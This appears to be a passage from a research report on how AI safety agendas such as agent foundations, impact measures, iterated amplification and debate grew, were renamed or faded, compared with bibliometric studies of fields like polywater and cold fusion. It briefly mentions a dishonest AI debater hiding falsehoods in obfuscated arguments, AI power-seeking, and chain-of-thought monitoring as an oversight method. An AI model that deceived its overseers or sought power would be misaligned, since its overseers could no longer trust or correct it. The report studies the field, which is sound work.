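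Other reviews from 2026 also reject the idea that greater capability makes models safer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) finds that capability and safety are only partly correlated in agents, and that safety training reduced weaknesses more than general improvement would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveys 40 agent-safety tests and notes early evidence that more capable models can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that a safety test should assess a model's potential for harm, so a newer model can rank below a weaker one simply because it knows how to help design a weapon.

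#### What it means for an absorbed agenda

Ren and his co-authors conclude in their forum summary that safety researchers and funders should leave problems that greater capability will solve to everyone else, and work on those that will remain. On this view, an absorbed agenda may have succeeded and still be a poor use of safety money. But it is hard to know which problems will remain. Ren and his co-authors note that TruthfulQA scores were less tied to capability among weaker models, and they expect sycophancy to change in the same way.

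Comparing models of different sizes also can't establish what a technique contributed. That requires a comparison in which capability can't explain the gain. The 2022 experiment at OpenAI comes close, because contractors preferred the model trained with preference learning to one more than 100 times its size, an improvement that scale alone had not produced. Preference learning improved people's satisfaction with the answers, but neither its popularity nor the number of papers about it can establish whether it made the models safer.

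## Research directions that shrank or stopped

When the mainstream absorbs a research agenda, many people still use its ideas. If an analyst can find no one using them, the agenda may have died, or its users may be working under a name the analyst hasn't searched for. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, the 2023 edition of the annual review, reports that the field had "no common knowledge" of which ideas people had abandoned and which they had only renamed.

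### Testing a suspected decline

A falling count can mean that a research direction faded, but it can also mean that researchers renamed the work, moved it to other venues or finished it. It makes sense to check for renaming first, because the later searches have to include every name the work has used.

| Possibility | Where to look | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Papers that cite the founding works; recent papers by the original authors | New papers pursue the same aim in a similar way under another label | The original authors now study unrelated problems, and citing papers mention the idea only in passing |
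| Move to other venues | Forums, preprints, company reports, authors' employers | Output falls in one place and rises by a similar amount in another | Output falls everywhere, and former members know of no private work |
| Completion | The agenda's own list of open problems; textbooks and reviews | Outsiders accept a result as the answer and use it as a tool | The main problems are still open |
| Fading | Authors, newcomers and papers under every known name | All three fall for several years | Some group still recruits and publishes |

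A negative result completes an agenda only if it answers the agenda's question. If one method did badly, the question is still open, though researchers may stop working on it.

Asking the people involved can save much of this searching. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety asked them about most of the agendas it listed as inactive or without public output, in case it had missed something. But former members may not know what others are doing, so their answers should supplement the search.

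### Agent foundations

In 2013, MIRI took up the mathematics of idealized agents. One problem in this area, called tiling, is how a system that redesigns itself could make sure the new version keeps the old one's goals.

In early 2017, MIRI moved much of its effort from agent foundations to new research directions that involved more engineering. According to its 2019 fundraising appeal, donations had helped it double its alignment research team in two years. MIRI reported limited progress on the 2017 directions in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) and announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling them back.

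In this announcement, MIRI was cutting the work that had taken priority over agent foundations, though an analyst could easily mistake it for the end of agent foundations itself. The research that MIRI (2020) found most interesting that year was on the theory of agents. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames describe how an agent's choices and its surroundings together determine what happens. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of decisions for agents that can't fully describe the world they live in. MIRI described its funding as good and held no fundraiser that winter, so lack of money wasn't the reason for the cuts.

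MIRI (2024) says it reduced its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it explained that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI. It still promised to support various technical programmes, but its agent foundations team left at the end of that June. Some alignment research continued, though a member of MIRI's communications team described it as much less than before.

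#### Two accounts of the departure

MIRI announced that it was parting ways with Abram Demski's team and that the researchers would continue independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and by August he had no funding.

MIRI's announcement and Demski's post both give a change of strategy as the cause. An analyst who read only the announcement would probably record a move, while one who read only the post would record a closure. Each would be partly right, because the team closed but some of its members carried on.

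Researchers also disagree about the broader reason the subject lost support. The usual explanation is that progress in language models made abstract theories of agency seem less relevant. Kosoy rejects the premise, writing in a note on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* that she did not expect plain foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots, to transform the world. If they did, she thought, it would be because they were implicitly doing reinforcement learning.

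#### Where the researchers went

The 2024 review listed MIRI's agent foundations team in its "Graveyard" of inactive work, with a note that some members continued to work on alignment elsewhere. A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed eight people under agent foundations, including Demski and his former MIRI colleague Sam Eisenstat, and also listed Demski under tiling. Demski says that research partners drifted apart over a decade, but that his circle seemed to share a project again after he talked with Garrabrant in spring 2025. This is one participant's impression, but it suggests that the group still existed.

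Kosoy and Appel continued under another heading, the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems. Arb Research, which compiles the review, lists them there as Kosoy and "Diffractor", Appel's forum name, so a search for "Alex Appel" would miss one of the two creators of infra-Bayesianism.

The subject has also attracted people from outside MIRI's team. Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the works listed for 2025, one of them with Marcus Hutter, a well-known theorist of idealized agents. Wyeth is not among the eight people named in the entry, so counting those names would have missed the most productive author on the list. Alex Altair's research group, Dovetail, ran a fellowship, which is a more direct sign of recruitment.

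#### Conference papers and other output

The number of agent foundations papers at Silva and Oduro's conferences hardly changed, but other topics grew so quickly that its share of safety papers fell almost to zero. Conference papers were also a small part of the output. The 2025 review lists 10 works under agent foundations, 4 under tiling, 10 under natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts and whether one mind's concepts can be translated into another's) and 6 under the learning-theoretic agenda. That is up to 30 works in a year, or fewer if some appear under more than one heading, compared with about eight papers at those conferences. About half of the works under agent foundations are forum posts, such as Altair's "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science". A post may take far less work than a paper, so the 30 works are better evidence that research continued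 than of how much there was.

#### Finished problems and missing money

Part of the programme may have ended because it succeeded. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or disproved. They gave an algorithm and proved that it has many of the properties they wanted, although it is far too slow for practical use. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to the 2023 review, puts logical inductors in the Graveyard without giving a reason. The 2016 result should count as at least partial completion. Tiling and other central problems are still open, so success does not explain the decline of agent foundations as a whole.

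The evidence suggests that this research moved from one institute to a looser group of researchers and now has a much smaller place in the field. It has not faded, but it has lost its main employer and its funding is hard to trace. The 2025 review lists no funder for agent foundations or tiling. Some of the money may appear under another heading, since the 2024 edition notes that Kosoy had funding for her work on "guaranteed safe AI", which seeks mathematical assurances about a system's outputs.

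Independent researchers often depend on small grants, so the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026 may have made it harder for them to get funding. Identifying who funds agent foundations now would require searching grant lists for the researchers' names, because a search for "agent foundations" would miss general support and grants for related work.

### Penalties on side effects

Impact measures address the problem of harmful side effects set out in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They penalize an AI system for changing the world more than its task requires. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured this change by how much an action alters the system's ability to pursue other goals. In simplified form:

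Penalized reward = reward for the action − λ × average change in ability

For each of several other goals, the change is the absolute difference between the system's ability to achieve that goal after the action and after doing nothing. The designer sets λ, the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot earns 5 points by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase, or 4 points by walking around it. Doing nothing would leave the robot able to earn 10 points on each of two other goals. The shortcut lowers one of these figures to 4 and leaves the other unchanged, so the average change is (6 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 points, and the shortcut is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 points. The longer route changes neither figure and is still worth 4 points, so the robot walks around the vase.

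Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it also penalizes the robot for becoming more able to pursue other goals. This connects side effects to power, and Turner later studied why many goals give an agent reason to seek power. The 2023 Graveyard shows this link as an arrow from impact measures to "power aversion".

That arrow does not show that the work continued. The same appendices list the status of research on power aversion at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, as unknown. Neither subject has its own heading in the 2024 or 2025 edition. The nearest work in 2025 includes a paper by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham on having AI systems increase people's long-term power, which is related but reverses the approach. The 2025 edition lists Turner under inoculation prompting, a method for stopping bad behaviour in training from spreading.

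Penalties on side effects have therefore probably faded as a training method, while the theory of power-seeking survives. This conclusion could be tested by searching the papers that cite the 2020 article for experiments that train a system with such a penalty, since many citations will only mention the idea. Neither the review nor its appendices give a cause. The decline may have happened because researchers now study different systems. It is fairly easy to calculate what would happen if an agent did nothing in a small simulated world, and much harder when a language model is talking to a person.

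### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, proposed a way to train a model on questions too hard for people to answer directly:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
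4. The model learns to give that combined answer by itself.
5. The process repeats with the improved model and harder questions.

The 2018 experiments used simple algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, so they did not show that the method would work on questions people care about.

The 2023 Graveyard names two successors, critiques and recursive reward modelling. With critiques, a model points out flaws in an answer to help a person judge it. With recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to judge work on harder tasks, then train the next model on those judgments. Both still aim to help people supervise work they can't check alone, but neither requires a person to build every answer from smaller ones.

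This research was still active in 2025, when the review listed the paper "Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing". Another branch led to the company Elicit, formerly a non-profit called Ought that studied how people could divide up difficult reasoning. In 2024, the review described Elicit's safety work as supervising how a model reaches an answer, not just the answer itself.

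Iterated amplification is best described as renamed and divided, although the original procedure has few visible users. Its founder and lead author, Christiano, left OpenAI in 2021 and worked on how to find out what a model knows but does not say. The 2024 review lists him at the US AI Safety Institute. Following his career alone would give a different impression, because others had taken up parts of the project he left.

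One of its branches, HCH, may have faded. HCH is an idealized version of the scheme in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. The 2023 Graveyard refers readers from HCH to QACI, a related theoretical proposal. QACI had its own heading in 2024 but none in 2025. An analyst who traced HCH only as far as QACI would have recorded a renaming and missed the later loss of the heading.

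### The revival of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed another form of supervision in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which made the better case. They hoped that skilled debaters would find it harder to defend a lie than to expose one. They supported this with an analogy from the theory of computation, in which a judge with limited time can settle far harder questions by hearing two perfect debaters than by working alone.

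Language models could not yet argue well, so the 2018 experiment used images of handwritten digits. The debaters took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that received no other input. With six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

Early tests of debate with people were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) found that reading an argument for each side did not make people's answers more accurate. Theorists had also identified that a dishonest debater could break a false claim into so many steps that the opponent couldn't find the faulty one, a problem called obfuscated arguments.

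The 2023 appendices put debate in the Graveyard with the note "is now called Critiques and ERO". ERO is externalized reasoning oversight, which means supervising the reasoning a model writes out. But researchers were still using the old name. That same year, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, reported that judges of debates between people reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

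Better language models then made it possible to test the proposal with AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. This setting favours debate because the debaters had information that the judges lacked. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate usually beat a single adviser. When judges had the same information as the debaters, however, results were mixed on whether debate was better than letting the judge answer directly.

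By 2025, debate had its own entry in the review, with six works. They include an experiment on controversial factual claims and a new protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving that tries to deal with obfuscated arguments. Irving, first author on the 2018 debate paper, had moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and then to Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff wrote several of the listed works. A reader who relied on the Graveyard would have concluded that debate research stopped and later restarted, although following Irving's work would have shown that it continued throughout.

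The change in AI systems explains the revival in experiments well, because these needed debaters that could argue in prose, but it explains the renewed theoretical work less well. Irving's moves and a new government institute willing to fund theoretical work were probably more important to that renewal.

### What the Graveyard records

Debate is one of several directions whose place in the review changed sharply from one edition to the next.

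| Direction | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Logical inductors in the Graveyard | MIRI's team in the Graveyard | Own entry, 10 works |
| Debate | Graveyard, as renamed | No heading | Own entry, 6 works |
| Externalized reasoning oversight | Successor to debate | Anthropic's agenda has no public output | Entry for chain-of-thought monitoring, 17 works |
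| Impact measures | Graveyard, with "power aversion" as successor | No heading | No heading |
| Iterated amplification | Graveyard, with two successors | Heading for task decomposition | No heading |
| Quantilizers | Graveyard | Heading for mild optimization | Entry for mild optimization, 4 works |
| AI based on human social instincts | Listed | Missing, then restored | Renamed "brainlike-AGI safety", 6 works |

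The reasoning and quantilizer rows are probably also renamings. Chain-of-thought monitoring has the same aim as externalized reasoning oversight. A quantilizer picks at random from a set of good actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one, which is a form of mild optimization. The 2025 entries do not show how closely the newer work follows the older proposals, so an analyst should check the newer papers' references before treating either pair as one agenda.

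The agenda in the last row was still active, but the 2024 edition left it out by mistake. Steven Byrnes, who works on the subject, noticed that his work was missing and posted a link to it, and the compilers then added a section. An analyst using the first version would have wrongly recorded the agenda as ended.

Counting Graveyard entries by year would also mix abandoned ideas with organizational changes. Most entries in 2023 were ideas, such as impact measures, while most in 2024 were organizations or teams, including the Future of Humanity Institute and two OpenAI teams. The 2024 edition lists David Krueger's laboratory both in the Graveyard, at Cambridge, and among the active groups, at Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

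The 2025 Graveyard includes "Science of Evals", even though evaluations had become so numerous that the compilers gave them their own section. The compilers also replaced the main division, between understanding and controlling models, with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. They split and merged many agendas too, so a missing heading is only weak evidence that the work stopped, and a reason to look for that work under other headings.

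Even individual entries need checking. A reader from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, found that the 2025 edition listed three of the company's works under invented titles, although the links led to real works. The entry also cited a critique that did not exist. The number of works was right, but searching another database for the invented titles would have found nothing, making an active group look inactive.

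### Causes that the record supports

To judge whether a departure or a lost grant caused a research direction to end, we need to know which came first. Demski lost his salary because MIRI closed his team, and nothing in MIRI's statements suggests that it closed the team because it had run out of money.

MIRI reported only that it had made less concrete progress on its 2017 research directions than it expected. That explains why its leaders looked elsewhere, but it gives outsiders little evidence about whether the ideas were wrong. By contrast, when Google DeepMind's researchers gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, they could point to a test in which a simpler method had done better.

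The best-documented case of founders leaving is OpenAI's Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it from 2023, aiming to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Resources were also a factor. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

A reader and one of the review's compilers disagreed about whether the agenda had also ended. The reader had seen no new work from OpenAI towards the team's stated goal. The compiler thought that OpenAI's Alignment Science team was continuing relevant work and that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda. The 2025 edition partly supports both views. It reports "no named successor to Superalignment" at OpenAI, but lists Leike at Anthropic and four new works on weak-to-strong generalization, the team's method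 of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Work on at least that method continued after the team ended, though the review estimates that only 2 to 20 full-time equivalents were working on it.

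## How rises and declines were measured in other fields

The 2023 *Shallow Review* treated debate as finished under that name, but by 2025 debate had its own heading again. Other apparent declines in AI safety may also be temporary. In older fields the outcome is usually known, so an analyst can check the same measures against it.

### Treating ideas as infections

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, adapted a model of epidemics. A scientist meets a new idea through someone who already publishes on it, spends some years learning, publishes, and eventually stops. The model divides N people into four groups: S could take up the idea, E are learning it, I are publishing on it, and R have stopped. Four equations give the yearly change in each group:

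dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Λ is the rate at which new people enter the pool, and β is the rate of effective contact with people who publish on the idea. The average apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years, and the average author stays active for 1/γ years. The ρ terms let repeated contact with active authors shorten the apprenticeship.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 people contains 900 who could take up the idea, 50 learners and 50 active authors. With β = 1.5, κ = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and the other rates at zero, about 68 people start learning in the first year, 25 learners become authors and 10 authors stop, so the number of active authors rises by 15. While nearly everyone in the pool is still available, an author recruits β people a year and stays active for 1/γ years on average, so the average number of recruits per author is R₀ = β/γ.

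Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to the number of authors in six fields. The last column of the table comes from a separate formula, in which the number of new papers in a year is proportional to the number of new authors raised to the power α.

| Field | Apprenticeship, years | Active period, years | R₀ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 | 1.28 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.13 |
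| Prions and scrapie | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 | 1.32 |
| Quantum computing | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.37 |

The curves fit well, but the model has nine adjustable numbers (five rates and four starting sizes), and the nanotube data cover only about 14 years. Some of the fitted values are hard to believe. The R₀ of 64 for cosmological inflation, a theory about the early universe, would mean that each author recruited 64 others. Bettencourt and colleagues explain that this fit depends mainly on how fast the pool grows and very little on the contact rate, so the value of 64 means little.

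None of the six fields had failed. The closest to failing was cosmic strings, a theory of defects left over from the early universe, which competed with inflation to explain how galaxies and larger structures formed. By the early 2000s, precise astronomical measurements favoured inflation, and fewer new authors took up cosmic strings each year. But Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to the cumulative number of authors, which would not fall even if many authors left the field.

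About 15% of the authors who had worked on either of the two rival theories had published on both (a Jaccard index of 15%), even though one theory was losing to the other. A similar overlap between two AI safety agendas would be poor evidence that they were merging.

The exponent α is also hard to interpret. When the number of new authors doubled, the number of new papers rose 2.5-fold in nanotubes but only 1.7-fold in prions. Research on H5N1, the bird flu virus, had an α of 0.87 while its author numbers were rising fast with no sign of levelling off, even though Bettencourt and colleagues regard a value below 1 as typical of a dying subject. Returning authors write many of each year's papers, so α may partly measure how many authors stay in the field.

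This work supports tracking newcomers to AI safety, since recruitment drives growth in the model. It gives less support to forecasts from fitted curves. The model predicted that quantum computing would begin levelling off within five to ten years, but its fixed rates could not account for the later boom in company laboratories and start-ups.

In the model, anyone who stops publishing counts as having left the field, so a safety researcher who joins a company and does unpublished work looks the same as one who gave up the subject. Apprenticeships can also be much shorter in AI safety, where a fellow may post a first paper within months, so yearly data would miss much of that recruitment.

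### When a field's authors become connected

A second line of work tracked fields by the largest connected group in their co-authorship networks. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) concluded that successful fields go from scattered small groups to one group containing most of the authors, and that "pathological" fields seemingly never do. The sample of eight fields included one failure, cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could occur near room temperature in a simple laboratory apparatus.

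Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, a project report on the same eight fields, give the details. They linked any two authors who had ever written a paper together and compared the number of links with the number of authors:

Links = A × (authors)^α

This α measures how fast the network becomes denser and is unrelated to the exponent for papers. If it is above 1, the average author gains collaborators as the field grows. Each time the number of authors doubled, links per author rose by 30% in inflation but barely changed in cold fusion.

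In a later manuscript, *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, Bettencourt and Kaiser added two much larger fields and estimated how many authors each network had when its large group began to form.

| Field | Papers | Authors | Density exponent | Authors when the large group began to form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5,135 | 3,410 | 1.38 | 121 |
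| String theory | 9,766 | 25,022 | 1.36 | 79 |
| Nanotechnology | 521,075 | 333,990 | 1.36 | 5,605 |
| Sustainability science | 20,455 | 36,984 | 1.27 | 5,054 |
| Cosmic strings | 2,443 | 2,292 | 1.21 | 178 |
| Quantum computing | 8,946 | 7,518 | 1.21 | 171 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,521 | 25,464 | 1.17 | not given |
| Prions and scrapie | 11,074 | 14,620 | 1.12 | 60 |
| H5N1 influenza | 604 | 1,281 | 1.05 | not given |
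| Cold fusion | 871 | 1,637 | 0.99 | none formed |

The evidence on failure comes from a single field, cold fusion. If that field did not form a large group, the 95% interval for the share of failed fields that do is 0 to about 97%. The density exponent doesn't clearly separate success from failure either, because the estimates for H5N1 (1.05 ± 0.03) and cold fusion (0.99 ± 0.02) are close.

Quantum computing's network did not become denser until about 1995, when new algorithms and experiments gave researchers something to share. A funder who applied this test in 1993 would have classed the field with cold fusion. Agent foundations has had a similarly long period with few people and few shared results, so a sparse network isn't enough to show that it has failed.

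Bettencourt and Kaiser's 2008 report suggests that the transition is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient, because very large collections that are not single fields can also go through it.

#### A test on 50 topics

Even the claim that the transition is necessary looks doubtful in a larger sample. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, took 189,000 preprints in condensed matter physics and had software sort them into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. In 22 topics, the authors came to form a dense connected group. Another 17 had a loose, treelike group whose members remained many steps apart, and 9 had little or no such group. (These add up to 48, and the paper doesn't explain the other two.)

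Most of these topics are established research areas. Citron and Way warn that a missing group doesn't mean a field is immature, since research groups in some fields rarely collaborate with one another.

The results also depended on which papers the database covered. When Citron and Way repeated the analysis with 660,000 records from the Web of Science, a database of published articles, ten experimental topics formed large groups that had not appeared in the preprint data. Experimental physicists were less likely to post preprints, so many of the papers that connected them were missing from that data. AI safety may have the opposite gap, because a network built from conference papers will lack links that exist only in preprints, company reports and forum posts.

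The result also depends on how long a link lasts. Citron and Way removed the link between two researchers if they had not worked together again within two, five or ten years. With a limit of two or five years, large groups formed much more slowly or not at all in some topics, and in one topic the group began to break up. The three-year networks recommended earlier for detecting departures could therefore make a healthy agenda look fragmented, so analysts should compare several limits.

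The safety and ethics network that Roytburg and Miller studied probably passes this test. About 34% of all pairs of authors could reach each other within seven steps, so the largest connected group must contain at least 34% of all authors, and about 58% if the other groups are tiny. But this is weak evidence of whether safety is a field of its own, because the network covers both safety and ethics researchers.

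There is also no fixed size at which an agenda should become connected. The estimates in the table range from 60 authors to more than 5,000, and the two broadest fields needed by far the most. Growth in the largest group is therefore better evidence when the analyst compares agendas of similar breadth.

### The collapse of polywater

In 1962, Soviet scientists reported that water condensed in very thin tubes had strange properties, including a high density and a low melting point. American researchers appeared to confirm the finding in 1969 and called the substance polywater, but it turned out to be ordinary water with impurities.

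Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 445 publications on polywater from 1962 to 1974 and compared them with 1,309 on cold fusion from 1989 to 2001. The table lines up the two topics by years before or after their peaks, which came in 1970 for polywater and 1990 for cold fusion.

| | 2 years before | 1 year before | Peak | 1 year after | 2 years after | 3 years after | 4 years after |
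|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater | 20 | 55 | 132 | 129 | 56 | 13 | 5 |
| Cold fusion | – | 246 | 320 | 177 | 96 | 96 | 65 |

Polywater publications doubled about every nine months between 1968 and 1970, while AI safety papers at the conferences Silva and Oduro studied took 11.5 months to double. In 1970, polywater also met two criteria of Khanbayov and Kurban's early-warning sign: it had grown 2.75-fold the year before and had between 5 and 300 papers. Rapid growth is thus good evidence that a topic has caught researchers' attention, but funders can't use it to predict whether the topic will last.

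Ackermann took six possible signs of a failed field from earlier studies:

- one or a few founding papers
- a rapid rise and fall in the number of authors
- researchers from several disciplines
- a rapid rise and fall in publications
- a preference for journals that publish quickly
- more authors per paper

The first four held for both fields. The number of authors per paper showed no distinctive pattern, and the evidence on fast journals was mixed. But Ackermann compared the two failures with scientific publishing as a whole, not with fields that grew equally fast and survived. AI safety also has founding papers, a rush of newcomers and people from several disciplines. Only the fall distinguishes the failures, and it happens too late to serve as a warning.

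Ackermann's figures may include an earlier sign of decline. Among polywater papers in indexed journals, the share in multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* dropped from 48% in 1970 to 21% in 1971, while the total stayed almost level. The next year the total fell by more than half. Fast, general journals may have cut back on polywater papers first, while slower journals were still printing papers from the boom. For AI safety, an analyst could compare preprints with conference papers, since preprints should fall before acceptances do. But this is only one case, and slower journals would gain share as any topic matured.

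Books and reports declined later than journal articles. Publications outside journals rose from 16 in 1970 to 23 in 1972, when they made up 41% of the total. Counting only journal articles would have made the decline look faster than it was. Counting only conference papers can similarly miss safety research that continues elsewhere.

Publications on anomalous water had already fallen 90% from their peak by the time its best-known defender, Boris Deryaguin, gave up the finding. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reported that Deryaguin, whose group first described the substance, now agreed with his opponents that impurities explained its properties. An analyst who waited for the founders to abandon an agenda would usually be late to recognize its decline.

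#### What happened to the people and the citations

*The Career Consequences of a Mistaken Research Project* (Diamond, 2009) found that scientists who wrote about polywater later received fewer citations than those who never did, whether they had argued for or against it. Diamond estimated the lifetime value of the lost citations at roughly $13,000 to $19,000. Because critics lost citations too, the loss seems to have come less from being wrong than from spending time on a topic that nobody needed to cite any more. The scientists drawn to polywater may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

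This is a reason to follow authors after they leave an agenda, and to separate critics from supporters. Critical papers increased the count of polywater papers, and they are probably doing the same now for sparse autoencoders.

In *Bibliometrics of a controversial scientific literature*, Ackermann found that self-citations had no significant effect on the polywater figures, though they can in principle keep a fading agenda's citations high.

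Ackermann's longer list also casts some doubt on the network finding that cold fusion researchers worked in separate groups. It has 50% more publications than Bettencourt and Kaiser's 871, even though it covers half as many years. Missing papers can make one connected group look like several, as the condensed matter study found. Rebuilding the network from the longer list would show whether the groups were separate.

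Polywater was a claim about a substance, so chemical analysis could refute it. Most AI safety agendas, such as scalable oversight, are aims that people can pursue by many methods, so one bad result rarely ends them. The closest parallel in AI safety is a specific technique with a clear alternative, as when a linear probe outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests.

### Fields gathered under a new label

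Nanotechnology began as a vision of building machines from individual molecules. In the early 2000s the US government started a national programme with a first-year budget of nearly half a billion dollars, and much chemistry, physics and materials science came to count as nanotechnology.

*Field Expansion and Contraction* (2018), by the sociologist Stine Grodal, follows five communities in nanotechnology: futurists, government officials, scientists, entrepreneurs and firms that sold services to the others. It describes how the label's meaning and its range of users first widened and later narrowed. Money gave people with little attachment to the original vision a reason to adopt the label. When the core communities later drew the field's boundaries more tightly, some work lost the label but did not necessarily stop.

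Bettencourt and Kaiser's network measure does not show this history. Nanotechnology has the same density exponent as string theory, a far narrower subject whose researchers have similar training. Nanotechnology's authors also formed a large connected group. A field can therefore score well on both measures when its label covers many kinds of work, so an analyst still has to check what the papers are about.

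This history is another reason to count AI safety under both a narrow and a broad definition, and to check whether grants led researchers to relabel their work. The comparison is weaker on timing, because a government programme takes years to plan and spreads its money over many agencies, while one large AI safety donor can change which work is fundable in a single call for proposals. The range of work labelled AI safety could therefore widen and narrow again too quickly for a yearly count to show either change.

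#### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology, the attempt to design living systems as engineers design machines, drew on genetics, chemistry and engineering. In *Mapping the Emergence of Synthetic Biology* (2016), Raimbault, Cointet and Joly analysed the field's publications and found four approaches: building with standard genetic parts, rewriting whole genomes, creating simple artificial cells, and altering the chemistry of existing cells. They suggest that "synthetic biology" was an umbrella term that helped researchers attract resources.

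The number of publications was still growing exponentially, but the share of newcomers and the structure of the co-authorship network had begun to stabilize around 2010. The paper count alone would not have shown this change. This is a good reason to track the share of newcomers in AI safety, although a wave of short fellowships could keep that share high even if few fellows stayed.

A small group of mostly American scientists was central to synthetic biology, partly because they also dealt with people outside universities. Co-authorship data could show that they were prolific, but Raimbault and colleagues needed biographies to find their outside roles. A study of AI safety would also need biographies, because a person there may matter more for running a fellowship or advising a donor than for writing papers.

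#### The new economic sociology

A field can also form without many new researchers. In the 1980s, American sociologists began to study markets and firms under the heading of the new economic sociology. *Where Did the New Economic Sociology Come From?* (Convert and Heilbron, 2007) found that many of them were already established in other specialties, such as the study of social networks, and had regrouped under the new label.

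Tracing its authors' earlier papers shows that the field continued existing research, whereas a keyword count would date it to the 1980s and suggest that it had no precursors. The same tracing would help with "mechanistic interpretability". If most authors who use a new AI safety label have long records on similar problems, the label has probably emerged faster than the research.

The sociologists' books and journal articles made this search possible. Many people in AI safety have a much shorter record, or one made up of forum posts and private company work. An author with no earlier conference papers may therefore have already worked on the subject.

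### When a leading scientist dies

Founders usually leave an agenda for reasons related to its prospects, so it is hard to tell whether their departure caused a decline. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin avoided much of this problem in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Such deaths have little to do with whether a research area is running out of ideas.

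"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" compared research areas whose leading scientist had died with similar areas whose leading scientist had lived, defining each area by finding articles with similar content. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by about a fifth, while the number by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by about 8%. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

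A simple count of papers could hide a fall among collaborators and a rise among outsiders. In an area with 100 papers a year, collaborators might write 20 and outsiders 80. A fall of a fifth leaves 16 papers by collaborators, and a rise of 8% gives about 86 by outsiders. The total is 102, so the area looks almost unchanged even though outsiders now write a larger share of its papers. This is a strong reason to divide an AI safety agenda's papers by whether their authors have worked with its founders.

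The study also suggests that an agenda can continue after its founding group leaves. Outsiders may stay away while a dominant figure is active and enter afterwards, so the analyst should keep counting for several years after that person leaves. Iterated amplification is a rough parallel, since others developed parts of it after its founder moved on.

But founders of AI safety agendas usually leave by moving to a company or a government institute rather than by dying. They often take colleagues with them and may remain influential. Some agendas also require access to a company's models and computing power, a barrier to outsiders that most biologists do not face. Eminent life scientists worked in established areas with many potential successors, whereas a safety agenda may have only five or ten people. If its founder leaves, there may be nobody nearby to take it up.

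### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

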